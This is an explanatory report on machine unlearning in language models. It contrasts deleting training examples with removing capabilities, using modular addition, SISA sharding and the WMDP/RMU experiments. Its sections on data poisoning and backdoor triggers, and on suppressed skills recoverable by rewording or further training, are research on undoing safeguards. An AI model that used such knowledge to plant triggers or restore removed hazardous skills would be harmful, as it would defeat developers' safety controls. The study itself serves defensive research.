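# Removing a Capability from a Language Model: Deleting Examples or Removing the Function

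## Examples, capabilities and the model used for comparison

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing something a neural network learned in training, which may be a person's data, a body of knowledge, or the ability to do a certain kind of task. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the word to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Most early work aimed to help companies comply with privacy law, because European data protection rules give people a right to have their data erased, even if a company has already trained a model on those data. The word is now also used for removing dangerous skills from large language models, such as the ability to help with chemical weapons or attacks on computers.

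Handling a privacy request and removing a dangerous skill both start with a list of examples. In a privacy request, the goal is to remove the listed examples, but examples of a dangerous skill are only a sample of it, so removing them may not remove the skill.

### Weights, training and generalisation

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has many billions of them. The text is converted to numbers, which the network combines with the weights by multiplying and adding to produce a guess at the next word. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights. Deletion is hard because the weights are not divided into separate documents or labelled by skill.

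Training sets the network's weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The procedure itself only lowers the error on the training examples, so researchers hold some examples back to test whether the network also does well on inputs that weren't in its training data. Success on these held-back examples is called generalisation. A network that does well in training but badly on the test has memorised the training examples.

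A capability is what a model can do across a whole class of inputs, including inputs it never saw in training. A language model is useful only because it can handle such inputs, since most of what users type does not appear word for word in the training data. A literal instance is one specific item that demonstrates the capability, such as a document, a string, or a question with its answer.

Why should fitting a finite list of instances produce anything beyond the list? A case small enough to check completely gives the best answer.

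### Addition modulo 113

Adding two numbers modulo 113 means adding them as usual and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. So 50 + 40 gives 90, and 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. Clocks work the same way with 12. The numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs to add, and a tester can try all of them, which is impossible for a skill like writing software.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on 30% of these sums, about 3,830, and kept the other 8,940 or so for testing. The network had one layer and used the transformer design behind today's language models. Each number was entered as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input marked 5 as closer to 6 than to 90. Training went through the full set of training sums 40,000 times. After about 1,400 passes the network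 had memorised them but still did badly on the test sums. After around 10,000 passes its accuracy on the test sums climbed to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, had earlier reported this kind of delayed generalisation and named it grokking.

The network therefore learned the full capability even though about 70% of the sums were left out of its training. If the other 30% are chosen at random, only about three in ten of the unseen sums can be answered by reversing one from training, as with 40 + 50 and 50 + 40. The network had found a way to add, though *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that transformers can use either of two quite different internal methods for this task. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and describes a shift from rote memory to "principled understanding". The argument here requires only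 that the network correctly answers sums it was not trained on.

Nanda and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call speculative, based on weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all the weights a little at every training step. Weight decay favours solutions that work with small weights. A memorised table needs more weight for each entry, while a method for adding needs the same amount however many sums it covers. Once the list is long enough, the method can fit the data with less weight than the table. Late in the run, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the network still answered correctly.

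This result depends on the share of sums used in training and on weight decay. With only 10% or 20% of the sums, the network had not generalised after 40,000 passes. With 60% or more, it generalised straight away. Without weight decay or some substitute for it, the network memorised the training sums and did not go on to generalise. The share needed also depends on the modulus. With a modulus of 401, Nanda and colleagues found that 20% of the sums was enough and 10% was not. So a skill survives the loss of most of its examples when the remaining ones still determine the rule and the training favours finding it.

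Addition is also an unusually simple case because one rule determines every answer. Growing a virus in a laboratory requires a method and many individual facts that can't be derived from a rule, so a model that never saw those facts may lack them.

### Three questions about one network

Suppose a network is trained on half the table, about 6,385 sums, and someone wants to remove a fifth of them. Those 1,277 sums are the forget set, the examples an unlearning method is given to remove. The other 5,108 training sums, or 40% of the table, are the retain set, the examples the method must preserve.

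The surest way to remove the listed examples is to discard the network and train a new one on the retain set alone, so that the forget set has no influence on the new weights. But the new network can still answer the sums in the forget set correctly. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 40% of the table, and it correctly answered more than 99.95% of the sums it had not seen. At that accuracy, a network would get at most about one sum wrong in a forget set of 1,277.

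In this report, example deletion means removing the influence of specified training examples and nothing more. It can succeed completely even if the model still gets the deleted items right. Triantafillou and colleagues, who call this task "untraining", point out that if a model that never saw an item gets it right, a model that has properly lost the item should too. Deletion only has to remove what training on the item added.

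A network could be altered to get exactly those 1,277 sums wrong and all others right. It would get a perfect unlearning score on a test made up of the forget set. But no network trained without those sums would behave like that, and anyone who tested the altered network on the whole table could identify the deleted sums from its errors. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, similarly object to common tests of unlearning because a model that refuses every question about the forget set can score very well while behaving quite unlike a model that never saw the data.

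Capability removal means making the model as unable to add modulo 113 as one that never learned to do so from any example. Testing for this requires sums outside the forget set, preferably ones that appeared in no training data. If the model answers them correctly, it still has the capability, even if it has completely forgotten the examples in the forget set.

Suppression keeps a capability from showing without removing it. Suppose a little extra training makes the network reply "I don't know" to every sum in the table. A tester who tries all 12,769 sums finds no correct answer, but the method for adding may still be in the weights, nearly unchanged, and the network may only have learned to refuse.

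To tell suppression from removal, a tester has to do more than repeat the same questions. They can reword the sums, or train the network a little further and measure how fast the skill returns. A network that never had the skill needs a lot of training to learn it, while one in which the skill is only suppressed may need very little. The recovery cost of a removed capability is the amount of further training needed to regain it.

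### Two models to compare with

All of these questions depend on a comparison with the retrained reference, the model one would get by training again from scratch without the removed data. For a large language model, this reference is usually hypothetical. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, note that retraining at that scale is often too expensive and that developers frequently no longer have access to all of the original data. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, points out that even finding the data to remove can take a lot of work, such as tracking down every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion-token training set. A hypothetical reference can still define success, provided everyone agrees on which data to leave out of its training.

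The two possible reference models often behave differently. Suppose someone trains a language model on a vast body of ordinary text with the 6,385 sums scattered through it. A reference model retrained without the forget set is still trained on 5,108 of the sums, and if it learns from them as the small network did, it adds modulo 113 almost perfectly. The other possible reference is a model retrained without the full set, meaning all the training examples that teach the capability, of which the forget set is usually a small part. This model is trained on the ordinary text and none of the sums, so it would have to guess, with a one in 113 chance of being right, unless the ordinary text had taught it enough about remainders to do somewhat better.

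The correct response to the same request, with the same list of 1,277 sums, therefore depends on which retrained model is used for comparison. An unlearning method should leave the network nearly unchanged to match the model retrained without the forget set, but it has to remove the skill to match the model retrained without the full set. In the second case, the method has to work from a list that contains only a fifth of the examples that taught the skill.

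Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of circles and stars. The data contain many circles and few stars, and the forget set consists of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three items still gets the circles right, because it can learn from the many that remain, but gets the star wrong. A model retrained without any circles or stars gets all of them wrong. Someone's private telephone number is like the star. The model can't work it out from the rest of the data, so deleting the example does what the number's owner wants. Sums modulo 113 are like the circles, because a model can still get the deleted sums right by learning from the others.

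If the forget set contains the full set, the two references are the same model, so the choice between them doesn't matter. This is rare for anything like knowledge. Liu (2024) gives the example of the statement that Joe Biden is the US president, which appears in news articles, books and casual messages in many different wordings. It is also unclear where a full set ends. Telling the time is addition modulo 12, so a children's lesson on reading a clock might belong to the full set for addition modulo 113. Someone has to decide what the full set includes, and the reference depends on that decision.

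### Why dangerous capabilities raise the stakes

A request to delete private data concerns a known list of items, but a government worried about chemical weapons cares how the model handles questions that nobody has written down yet. The developer can collect a few thousand hazardous documents as a forget set, but a malicious user has no reason to ask only about what they contain. If the rest of the training data teaches the skill as well as 40% of the table teaches addition, the model can still answer that user after every listed example is gone.

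How useful suppression is depends on who holds the weights. When a company runs a model on its own computers, users send text and get text back. The company can filter both, watch for misuse, close accounts, and decide whether anyone may train the model further. As long as the suppression holds, a suppressed capability may do little harm under those conditions.

CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on open-weight models, describes them as models whose weights anyone can reuse, modify or adapt. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters and train it on whatever they like, out of the developer's sight. The work needed to recover a suppressed capability is then about the only obstacle to using it, and the developer cannot recall the copies to fix a mistake. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also finds that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to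 remove, according to *AI Safety Report 2026* by the German news site Heise.

In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a capability that companies now restrict with filters will be available in about a year in open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

### Three views of what unlearning should do

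Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only deleting examples, judged by comparison with a model retrained without the forget set. They think every other kind of "forgetting" needs a different name and a different test. Triantafillou and colleagues' definition supports the view that the listed examples of a dangerous capability only represent that capability, so the unlearned model must match one that never trained on any example of it. Alkhatib and colleagues would replace the goal of resembling a retrained model with a statistical guarantee on the deployed model's outputs, whatever data it was trained on.

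## The case for deleting only specified examples

A forget set is a list of training examples, so anyone who has it can check whether a document is on it, and two engineers who retrain a model without those documents are carrying out the same task. Yoon and colleagues base their case on this, since nobody has a comparable list for a "harmful capability". A developer who wants a model to stop helping with bombs has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also much of the chemistry behind them, and can't find the answer in the training data. Single facts raise the same problem. If a model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, should it also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? A request to forget Stephen King could refer to his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations.

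Yoon and colleagues don't think a better description of the target would solve this. A developer with every bomb-related document would still have to decide how much the model may say, and two companies with the same data could reasonably decide differently. By contrast, nobody's wishes affect what a model would be like if it had never trained on 1,277 particular sums.

Deleting only specified examples still involves a policy choice, since a developer who gathers virology papers into a forget set has to judge which virology is dangerous. But that judgement is finished once the list exists, and the test of whether the deletion succeeded no longer depends on it. Privacy requests require little such judgement, because the documents to delete are the ones about the person who asked.

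### The formal definition

Two training runs on the same data end with different weights, because the weights start at random values and the examples come in random order. Deletion therefore can't be defined as producing one particular set of weights. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) instead required that training on an example and then unlearning it produce the same models with the same probabilities as never training on it. Yoon and colleagues call this standard exact unlearning and accept that large models can rarely meet it.

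The usual relaxation is (ε, δ)-unlearning, which lets the probabilities differ a little. Let R be any collection of possible weight settings, for instance all those with which a model answers a certain question correctly. Two conditions must hold for every R:

- P(unlearned model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in R) + δ
- P(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model in R) + δ

Here e is about 2.718, ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. If retraining without the forget set gives a model that answers the question correctly with probability 0.20, unlearning may give one with probability at most 0.20 × 1.105 + δ, or about 0.221 + δ. When δ is zero, the second condition sets a lower limit of about 0.181. A method that made the model fail the question every time would therefore violate the definition, as would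 one that left it answering correctly every time. With ε = 1, the upper limit rises to about 0.54, which is a much weaker guarantee. Liu asks who should decide what value is good enough.

The definition must hold "for every R", so R could be all the models that can write working malware, or all those that regain the skill within 100 steps of further training. If a retrained model has a 0.20 probability of being in R, an unlearned model must have nearly the same probability. A method that only suppresses a skill therefore fails the definition whenever the retrained reference lacks the skill, however well the model behaves in ordinary tests. This is probably the best technical argument for the view, and it applies to definitions that compare weights. Yoon and colleagues also allow definitions that compare only outputs on a chosen range of prompts, and a model could satisfy one of those with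 the skill still in its weights.

Most methods for large networks have no proof that they meet any such definition. They adjust the finished weights by rules of thumb, and researchers then measure how close the result is to retraining. Liu describes a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which entrants had to produce 512 unlearned copies of a small network trained on images of faces. The aim was to match 512 retrained copies that the organisers kept secret. On the organisers' scale, retraining scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12, and a simple baseline about 0.06.

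### Exact deletion by retraining on shards

Bourtoule and colleagues found a way to delete examples exactly without retraining everything, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. For example, a developer with 250,000 shopping records, the size of one of their datasets, divides them into 20 non-overlapping shards of 12,500 and trains a separate network on each. The networks exchange nothing during training. The developer splits each shard into 50 slices of 250 records, trains the network on the first slice and saves the weights, then adds the second slice, trains and saves again, and continues until every slice has been added. The 20 networks classify a new customer by majority vote.

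Suppose a customer whose record is in slice 31 of shard 7 asks the developer to delete it. The developer reloads the weights that network 7 had after slice 30 and retrains from there without the record. The other 19 networks never trained on the record, so they need no change. As Liu points out, nobody has to test whether the deletion worked, because the procedure rules out any remaining influence.

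The saving shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. Eight deletions scattered at random affect between six and seven of the 20 shards on average, and 39 affect about 17. On the shopping data, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a 4.63-fold speed-up over full retraining for eight requests, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36-fold, and the share of photographs with the right label among the network's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. One shard of ImageNet holds about 64 photographs per category, compared with nearly 1,300 in the whole collection. In a related test, starting from a network already trained on public data greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, but retraining shards then cannot delete anything from the public data.

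Sharding reduces the compute needed for deletion because each network trains on only one shard, but it can also keep the networks from learning a general skill, which takes many examples together. Nanda and colleagues' network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the addition table, while networks trained on 10% did not. Splitting that 30% into 20 shards would give each network 1.5% of the table. Very likely none of them would learn to add, so a vote among them wouldn't help.

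Large language models depend on this kind of combination, and Liu notes that splitting data and models this way goes against what developers know about scaling. Later researchers have improved the partitioning or retrained only small add-on modules called adapters. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that cost and scale still conflict and that this pushes developers towards approximate methods.

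### Memorisation and cross-influence

Whether deletion changes what a model can do depends on what the deleted examples contributed. Triantafillou and colleagues use two scores to measure this. One is an example's memorisation score, which is the probability that a model trained on all the data gives the example's recorded answer, minus the probability that a model trained without that example does. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair" in the data. If 95% of models trained with it answer "chair" and 1% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.94. For 50 + 40 in the addition table, both probabilities are close to 1, so the score is close to zero.

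Cross-influence is the same subtraction with a different item in the test. It measures how much training on one example changes the chance of a correct answer to another. Together the two scores predict what exact deletion will do:

- If both are low, deletion changes nothing. The network still answers 50 + 40, and the right response to the request is to leave the weights as they are.
- If memorisation is high and cross-influence low, the model loses the deleted item and little else, as with a private telephone number.
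- If both are high, deletion takes a wider ability with it. Suppose a single document in the training data explains a cipher, and the model relies on it to read every message in that cipher. Without the document it can read none of them.

Each score measures the influence of one example, so the scores can mislead about the effect of deleting many examples together. If a telephone number appears twice in the data, each copy may score near zero because the other copy is enough, but deleting both removes the number. Similarly, no single sum matters much to a network trained on 30% of the addition table. Deleting two-thirds of those sums would leave 10% of the table, and Nanda and colleagues' networks did not learn to add from 10%. A developer therefore has to measure the influence of the forget set as a whole.

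Differential privacy has the same problem. This training method, which usually adds noise, limits how much any single example can change the resulting model. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that deleting one example from such a model requires no action. Bourtoule and colleagues had rejected this as a form of deletion because the example's influence is small but never zero. The guarantee also weakens quickly for long lists, since the standard bound multiplies ε by the number of examples. With ε = 0.1 and a forget set of 1,277 sums, the bound is 127.7, and e^127.7 has 56 digits, so the condition rules out practically nothing.

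### Derived capabilities

Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a skill or habit that comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond its examples, and they give two cases.

In the first, a company trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and later has to make its model unlearn this material. Suppose the model would solve 40% of a set of new problems without the borrowed reasoning and solves 55% with it. If the company trains the model to refuse the questions in the borrowed dataset, a test on those questions won't detect any remaining benefit, but the model will still solve 55% of the new problems. Proper deletion would lower that to 40%. The company may not keep the extra 15 points merely because they are useful, and Yoon and colleagues admit that many developers will find this uncomfortable. They recommend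 testing with new problems of the same general kind and comparing the score with that of the retrained reference.

Deletion should therefore also go no lower than 40%. If the retrained reference can do something, the model learned it, or could have learned it, from data that nobody asked to remove, so deletion should leave that ability intact, even if it is dangerous.

The second case is data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training data so that the model later misbehaves. The aim is to remove that misbehaviour, not just the model's ability to recite the altered examples, so poisoning directly tests whether a method removes more than the listed items.

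Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran this test on eight methods. They poisoned a training set, trained a model on it, gave each method every poisoned example as its forget set, and allowed it up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. One attack aimed to lower overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Altering 750 images, or 1.5%, lowered accuracy to 81.67%, and altering 1,250 lowered it to 69.62%. Retraining without the poison gave 89.24%. The best method, which continued training on the clean images, reached 87.71% after the smaller attack and 86.69% after the larger one. Replacing the network's last layers and training the new ones gave 49.90% and 43.26%, far worse than the poisoned models. Gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set, reduced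 accuracy to chance.

Continued training looks like a near success here. But Pawelczyk and colleagues found that it typically failed against two other attacks, though accuracy stayed competitive. One attack made the network misclassify a few images that the attacker had chosen. The other added faint random noise to some training images and then checked whether the finished network still responded to that exact noise. No method succeeded against every attack, either on images or on film reviews given to GPT-2, a small language model. Yet most of the methods did well on the standard privacy test, which is used to infer from a model's error on an example whether the example was in its training data, so an auditor using only that test would have approved them.

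Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects of poisoned examples are hard to undo. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so reversing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. They also seem to move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, in which case more training on clean data would not reverse the change. The evidence for both reasons comes from much simpler models, so they are plausible but not settled.

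*MUBox* (2025) reports better results. In its tests, also with all the poison known, all but five methods removed a backdoor, meaning a hidden response to a trigger such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The methods did worse against wrong labels, and after two of them the attack still succeeded almost every time. Methods that start from a complete list therefore remove a derived behaviour only some of the time, and a developer can't tell whether a method will work from its record on another kind of poison. The models tested were also small by today's standards. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) notes that if the developer has found only part of the poison, even full retraining brings the trigger back.

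The experiments are evidence against the methods but support the definition, because comparison with retraining without the poison exposed the failures. A test that only asked the model to repeat the poisoned examples would have missed them.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that nobody can retrain a frontier model just to see how it would have turned out without the disputed data. Yoon and colleagues answer that a goal can be clear even when it can't be reached, and that a developer who can't retrain should name the best available substitute. This could be a checkpoint saved before training on the disputed data, a repeat of only the later training stage that used it, or a retraining study on a smaller model.

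Restarting from a saved checkpoint works well when the data arrived late in training, because the checkpoint never trained on them. It works much less well when the data are scattered throughout training. A small-scale study can give the wrong answer about whether an ability survives deletion. In modular addition, a fifth of the table was too little to learn from with a modulus of 113 but enough with a modulus of 401. Liu suggests that companies that regularly retrain their main models could collect deletion requests and honour them all at the next retraining, perhaps once a year. That would make exact deletion affordable for privacy requests, though a year is a long time to wait to remove a weapon recipe. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) pursues exact deletion in language models with billions of weights, so the objection that it is impractical at that scale may weaken. Outsiders would still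 have to trust the developer's account of what was deleted, since the weights alone may not prove which data were used in training.

Another objection is that users only see outputs, so a model that reliably doesn't answer is good enough. Yoon and colleagues agree if the only goal is to control outputs, but they deny that this is deletion. They point to cases where rewording a question, translating it or training the model a little further brought the "forgotten" material back. Their reply is decisive for an open-weight model, which anyone can train further, but a company that runs its own model may only need to control its outputs.

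The objection most relevant to dangerous capabilities is that the retrained model may be the wrong standard. It may make up an answer where it lacks the facts, and it may still answer because the same information appears elsewhere in the data. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but say they fall outside the scope of deletion, which removes the influence of a specified set of data. Deletion doesn't make a model truthful or stop it from using what it learned from the remaining data. They consider making the model withhold an answer anyway to be a policy decision, and ask only that people describe and test it as one.

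This reply works for personal data and copyright. A person whose record a company has deleted has no claim against what the model learned from other people's records. For a dangerous capability, the reply concedes the critics' point, because matching the retrained reference makes nobody safer if that reference can still help with a chemical weapon. Yoon and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They call removal for safety valuable work, but want it to have a separate name, or at least a qualifier tied to a stated guarantee. Their argument establishes what a claim of deletion should mean, but gives no reason to think that deleting examples will make a model safe.

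### When deleting examples removes the capability

Deleting the specified examples also removes the capability when the forget set contains every example that teaches it, because both goals then have the same retrained reference model. This is true of poisoning when all the poisoned examples are known, since only they teach the trigger and a model retrained without them doesn't respond to it. Deleting the borrowed reasoning would still leave the model with the mathematical ability it had from other data.

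Triantafillou and colleagues note that the goals would also coincide if deleting the forget set destroyed the whole pattern that the remaining examples belong to, but they don't expect this in practice. Modular addition comes close, because a network trained on only a tenth of the addition table doesn't learn to add. Deleting an incomplete list of examples can therefore sometimes remove the general skill. To rely on this, a developer would need to know how many examples the skill requires, and nobody knows that number for writing malware or growing a virus.

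A complete list of examples helps only if the deletion works, and the methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tested failed even with complete lists. For broad abilities, there may be no complete list. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in images, which almost any photograph helps to teach, so there is no particular part of the data to leave out. They restrict their definition to behaviours for which such a part exists.

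## The case for removing the whole capability

Triantafillou and colleagues base their definition of capability removal on a textbook distinction between training, which lowers a network's error on a finite list of examples, and learning, which lowers its error on the whole range of inputs the examples came from. Deleting examples undoes training, but a method that undoes learning also has to change how the network responds to inputs outside the forget set, because learning changed how it responds to inputs outside the training set.

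### The definition

Call the training data D and the training procedure A, so that A(D) is the trained model. Let S_full be the full set and S the forget set. An unlearning method U takes the trained model, the forget set and the training data. It succeeds if

U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from A(D without S_full).

Triantafillou and colleagues call this a sketch and leave open how to measure "indistinguishable", though (ε, δ)-unlearning offers one way.

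The method may use D, so it could treat a forget set of 1,277 sums as examples of a pattern and search D for the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues ask when such a search is worth the money and when a developer should rely on the method to generalise. They also ask what share of the full set a method needs, and regard both questions as unexplored. The search may be impossible for published language models, because outside researchers often don't know what the training data contained. A forget set may then include documents that the model never trained on, and Triantafillou and colleagues suggest widening the definition to allow this.

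### One sum, two requests

Suppose a network trained with differential privacy does modular addition almost perfectly. If someone asks the developer to delete the sum 50 + 40, the developer doesn't have to do anything. But if someone submits the same sum as a sample of modular addition and asks for the skill to be removed, the developer has to change the weights enough to reduce accuracy from nearly 100% to about one in 113, which is a large change.

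The same thing happens without differential privacy whenever the forget set contains only examples with low memorisation scores. In general, as a model generalises better, deleting examples takes less work and removing a capability takes more, so a method that is good at deletion may be useless for safety.

The choice of goal also affects which tests are appropriate. A model can pass the standard privacy test on the forget set and still have the skill. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that running the same test on examples of the capability outside the forget set could expose this failure. They also discuss a known weakness of gradient ascent. When a developer trains a model not to produce a certain sentence, the probability moves to other sentences, including paraphrases, so the training suppresses that sentence without removing the knowledge it expresses.

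### Rebuilding a skill from harmless knowledge

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give another reason why lists are not enough. They describe knowledge as fairly localised, like a single fact, and capabilities as the product of many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model that has unlearned every document about a certain software exploit may retain knowledge of how programs handle input and how to write code, and it might work out the exploit from those. In chemistry, a model without one synthesis route might produce another that starts from different materials and is harder to detect.

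Barez and colleagues present these as risks and report no experiment of their own in which a model did this. The argument is plausible for exploits, which a capable programmer can work out from general principles, but weaker for skills that depend on laboratory facts nobody can derive.

If the argument is right, it is also a problem for Triantafillou and colleagues' definition. A model retrained without any document about the exploit still trains on ordinary programming. If that model can rebuild the exploit from what it learned, so can an unlearned model that matches it perfectly. The developer could count ordinary programming as part of the full set, but then removing the exploit would also remove the ability to program.

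Removal can also weaken a model's own safeguards. A coding assistant with no knowledge of security flaws can't warn a user about one, and it may write insecure code without recognising the problem. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be only one part of a safety programme, and they call for research into other ways to control capabilities. Their work supports the claim that the capability is what matters, but they doubt that unlearning can remove it.

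### How a method aims at a domain

The best-known attempt to remove a whole field of dangerous knowledge from a language model comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The paper published 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because publishing dangerous material would help attackers, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to it, resembles it or forms one component of it.

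The accompanying unlearning method is called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) in later papers. It works on activations, the numbers that a layer produces for each piece of text and passes to the next layer.

1. The developer collects hazardous text as the forget set and ordinary text as the retain set. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers from which the question writers had worked, and for cybersecurity, passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set came from Wikipedia. The method never trains on the benchmark questions.
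2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and chooses one layer to work on.
3. The developer picks a random direction u, which is a list of numbers with total length 1, and multiplies it by a constant c.
4. Training changes the weights so that the activations for hazardous text move towards c·u, while those for ordinary text stay close to the frozen copy's.

Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

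L = Σ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² + α Σ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

The first sum runs over the pieces t of hazardous text and the second over the pieces of ordinary text. M_updated and M_frozen are the activations of the two copies, and α sets the weight given to preserving ordinary abilities. Suppose there were two activations instead of thousands, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). A hazardous word with activations (3, 4) adds (6 − 3)² + (8 − 4)² = 25 to the penalty. If an ordinary word's activations drift from (2, 1) to (2, 2), that adds α.

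The target is the same for every hazardous text and contains nothing about any particular document. The network can therefore lower the penalty by treating a whole kind of text differently, including texts outside the forget set. Li and colleagues also describe a version called CUT, which replaces the random direction with one meant to represent ignorance. They compute it by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at penetration testing" from those for the same sentence with "a novice". Their published scores for CUT, in per cent, with 25 as the score for guessing, were:

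| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The lowest biology score any of them reached was 45.2%. Li and colleagues also tested both models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish, and the models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. So unlearning also affected more dangerous material than the benchmark covers, though the same project wrote both sets. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

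### What a low score shows

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't prove danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. This is reasonable for an unaltered model, but after RMU a low score could also result from the network scrambling its activations whenever a question looks hazardous. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes much of the effect of such methods to this injected noise.

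Li and colleagues checked for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on half the questions to read the right answer from the model's activations, then tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran an automated attack that searches for text to add to a prompt to get the model to answer. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The attack covered only two prompts, one from biology and one from cybersecurity, and neither check involved training the model further. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists a "suppressed but recoverable skill" as the characteristic failure of removal for safety, and a multiple-choice test of the finished model can't rule that out.

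The gibberish is a sign that the method missed the goal in Triantafillou and colleagues' definition, because a model that had never trained on hazardous biology would still write fluent English about it, perhaps with wrong facts. A retrained model might also score above chance by using general biology to eliminate unlikely options, in which case a score of 25% means that the method removed too much. The correct score is unknown because nobody retrained Zephyr-7B without the hazardous texts.

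The general-knowledge test provides better evidence of excessive removal. CUT largely preserved scores in college biology and computer science but sharply lowered them in virology and computer security, including on introductory material. The retain set, Wikipedia, provided little information for separating hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

RMU also doesn't work equally well on every model. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested it on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They used a combined score from 0 to 1 that rises as WMDP accuracy falls and drops if the model loses general ability. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B but changed it by no more than 0.01 on the other three. RMU uses a fixed α, and the best value varied widely between models, so more tuning might have helped.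 Researchers still use WMDP and compare new methods with RMU, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does with two small models.

### A sample doesn't name its capability

Suppose a developer receives 1,277 sums modulo 113 and must remove the capability they represent. That capability could be addition modulo 113, addition with any modulus, or arithmetic in general. All three include every sum on the list, but each has a different full set of examples and therefore a different retrained reference. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a forget set smaller than the full set doesn't determine which behaviour it represents.

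Yoon and colleagues consider this a reason to keep to the list. Critics can reply that a list doesn't avoid the choice when the purpose is safety, because the person who compiled it had some capability in mind. But they still have to describe that capability, and Barez and colleagues expect this to take several attempts. They compare it to designing rewards for a system that learns by trial and error. Designers often find that the system scores well in an unintended way, and they have to revise the reward. Developers would similarly revise the target each time a harmful capability appeared in a new form.

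Broad abilities are even harder to specify. Some, such as edge detection, have no natural full set of examples, as Triantafillou and colleagues concede, and more careful wording can't create one. Three lines of work try to specify what to remove without a complete list of examples.

### Describing the unwanted data as a distribution

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, replace the full set with a probability distribution. A distribution gives the probability of every possible item, including items that appear in no dataset. Let p₁ be the distribution of unwanted material, p₂ the distribution to preserve, and p the distribution of the data after editing. They require

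KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution predicts data drawn from the first and is zero when the two are identical. α is the minimum distance from the unwanted material, and ε is the maximum damage to the rest.

Bell curves show how the two limits conflict. Suppose all the curves have a standard deviation of 1, so that the divergence between two of them is half the squared distance between their centres. If p₁ has its centre at 0 and p₂ at 2, the divergence between them is 2. Setting p equal to p₂ achieves a removal of 2 at no cost. Moving p's centre further away to 4 raises removal to 8, but now p is also 2 away from p₂, at a cost of 2. In general, for any α above KL(p₁‖p₂), the smallest possible cost is

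ε = (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))².

If p₂'s centre is at 0.5 instead, the curves overlap heavily. Removal can then reach only 0.125 without damaging p₂, and a removal of 2 does 1.125 of damage. Dangerous virology and vaccine research probably overlap similarly, which would explain why removing one tends to damage the other. Text doesn't follow bell curves, but Allouah and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for a wider family of distributions.

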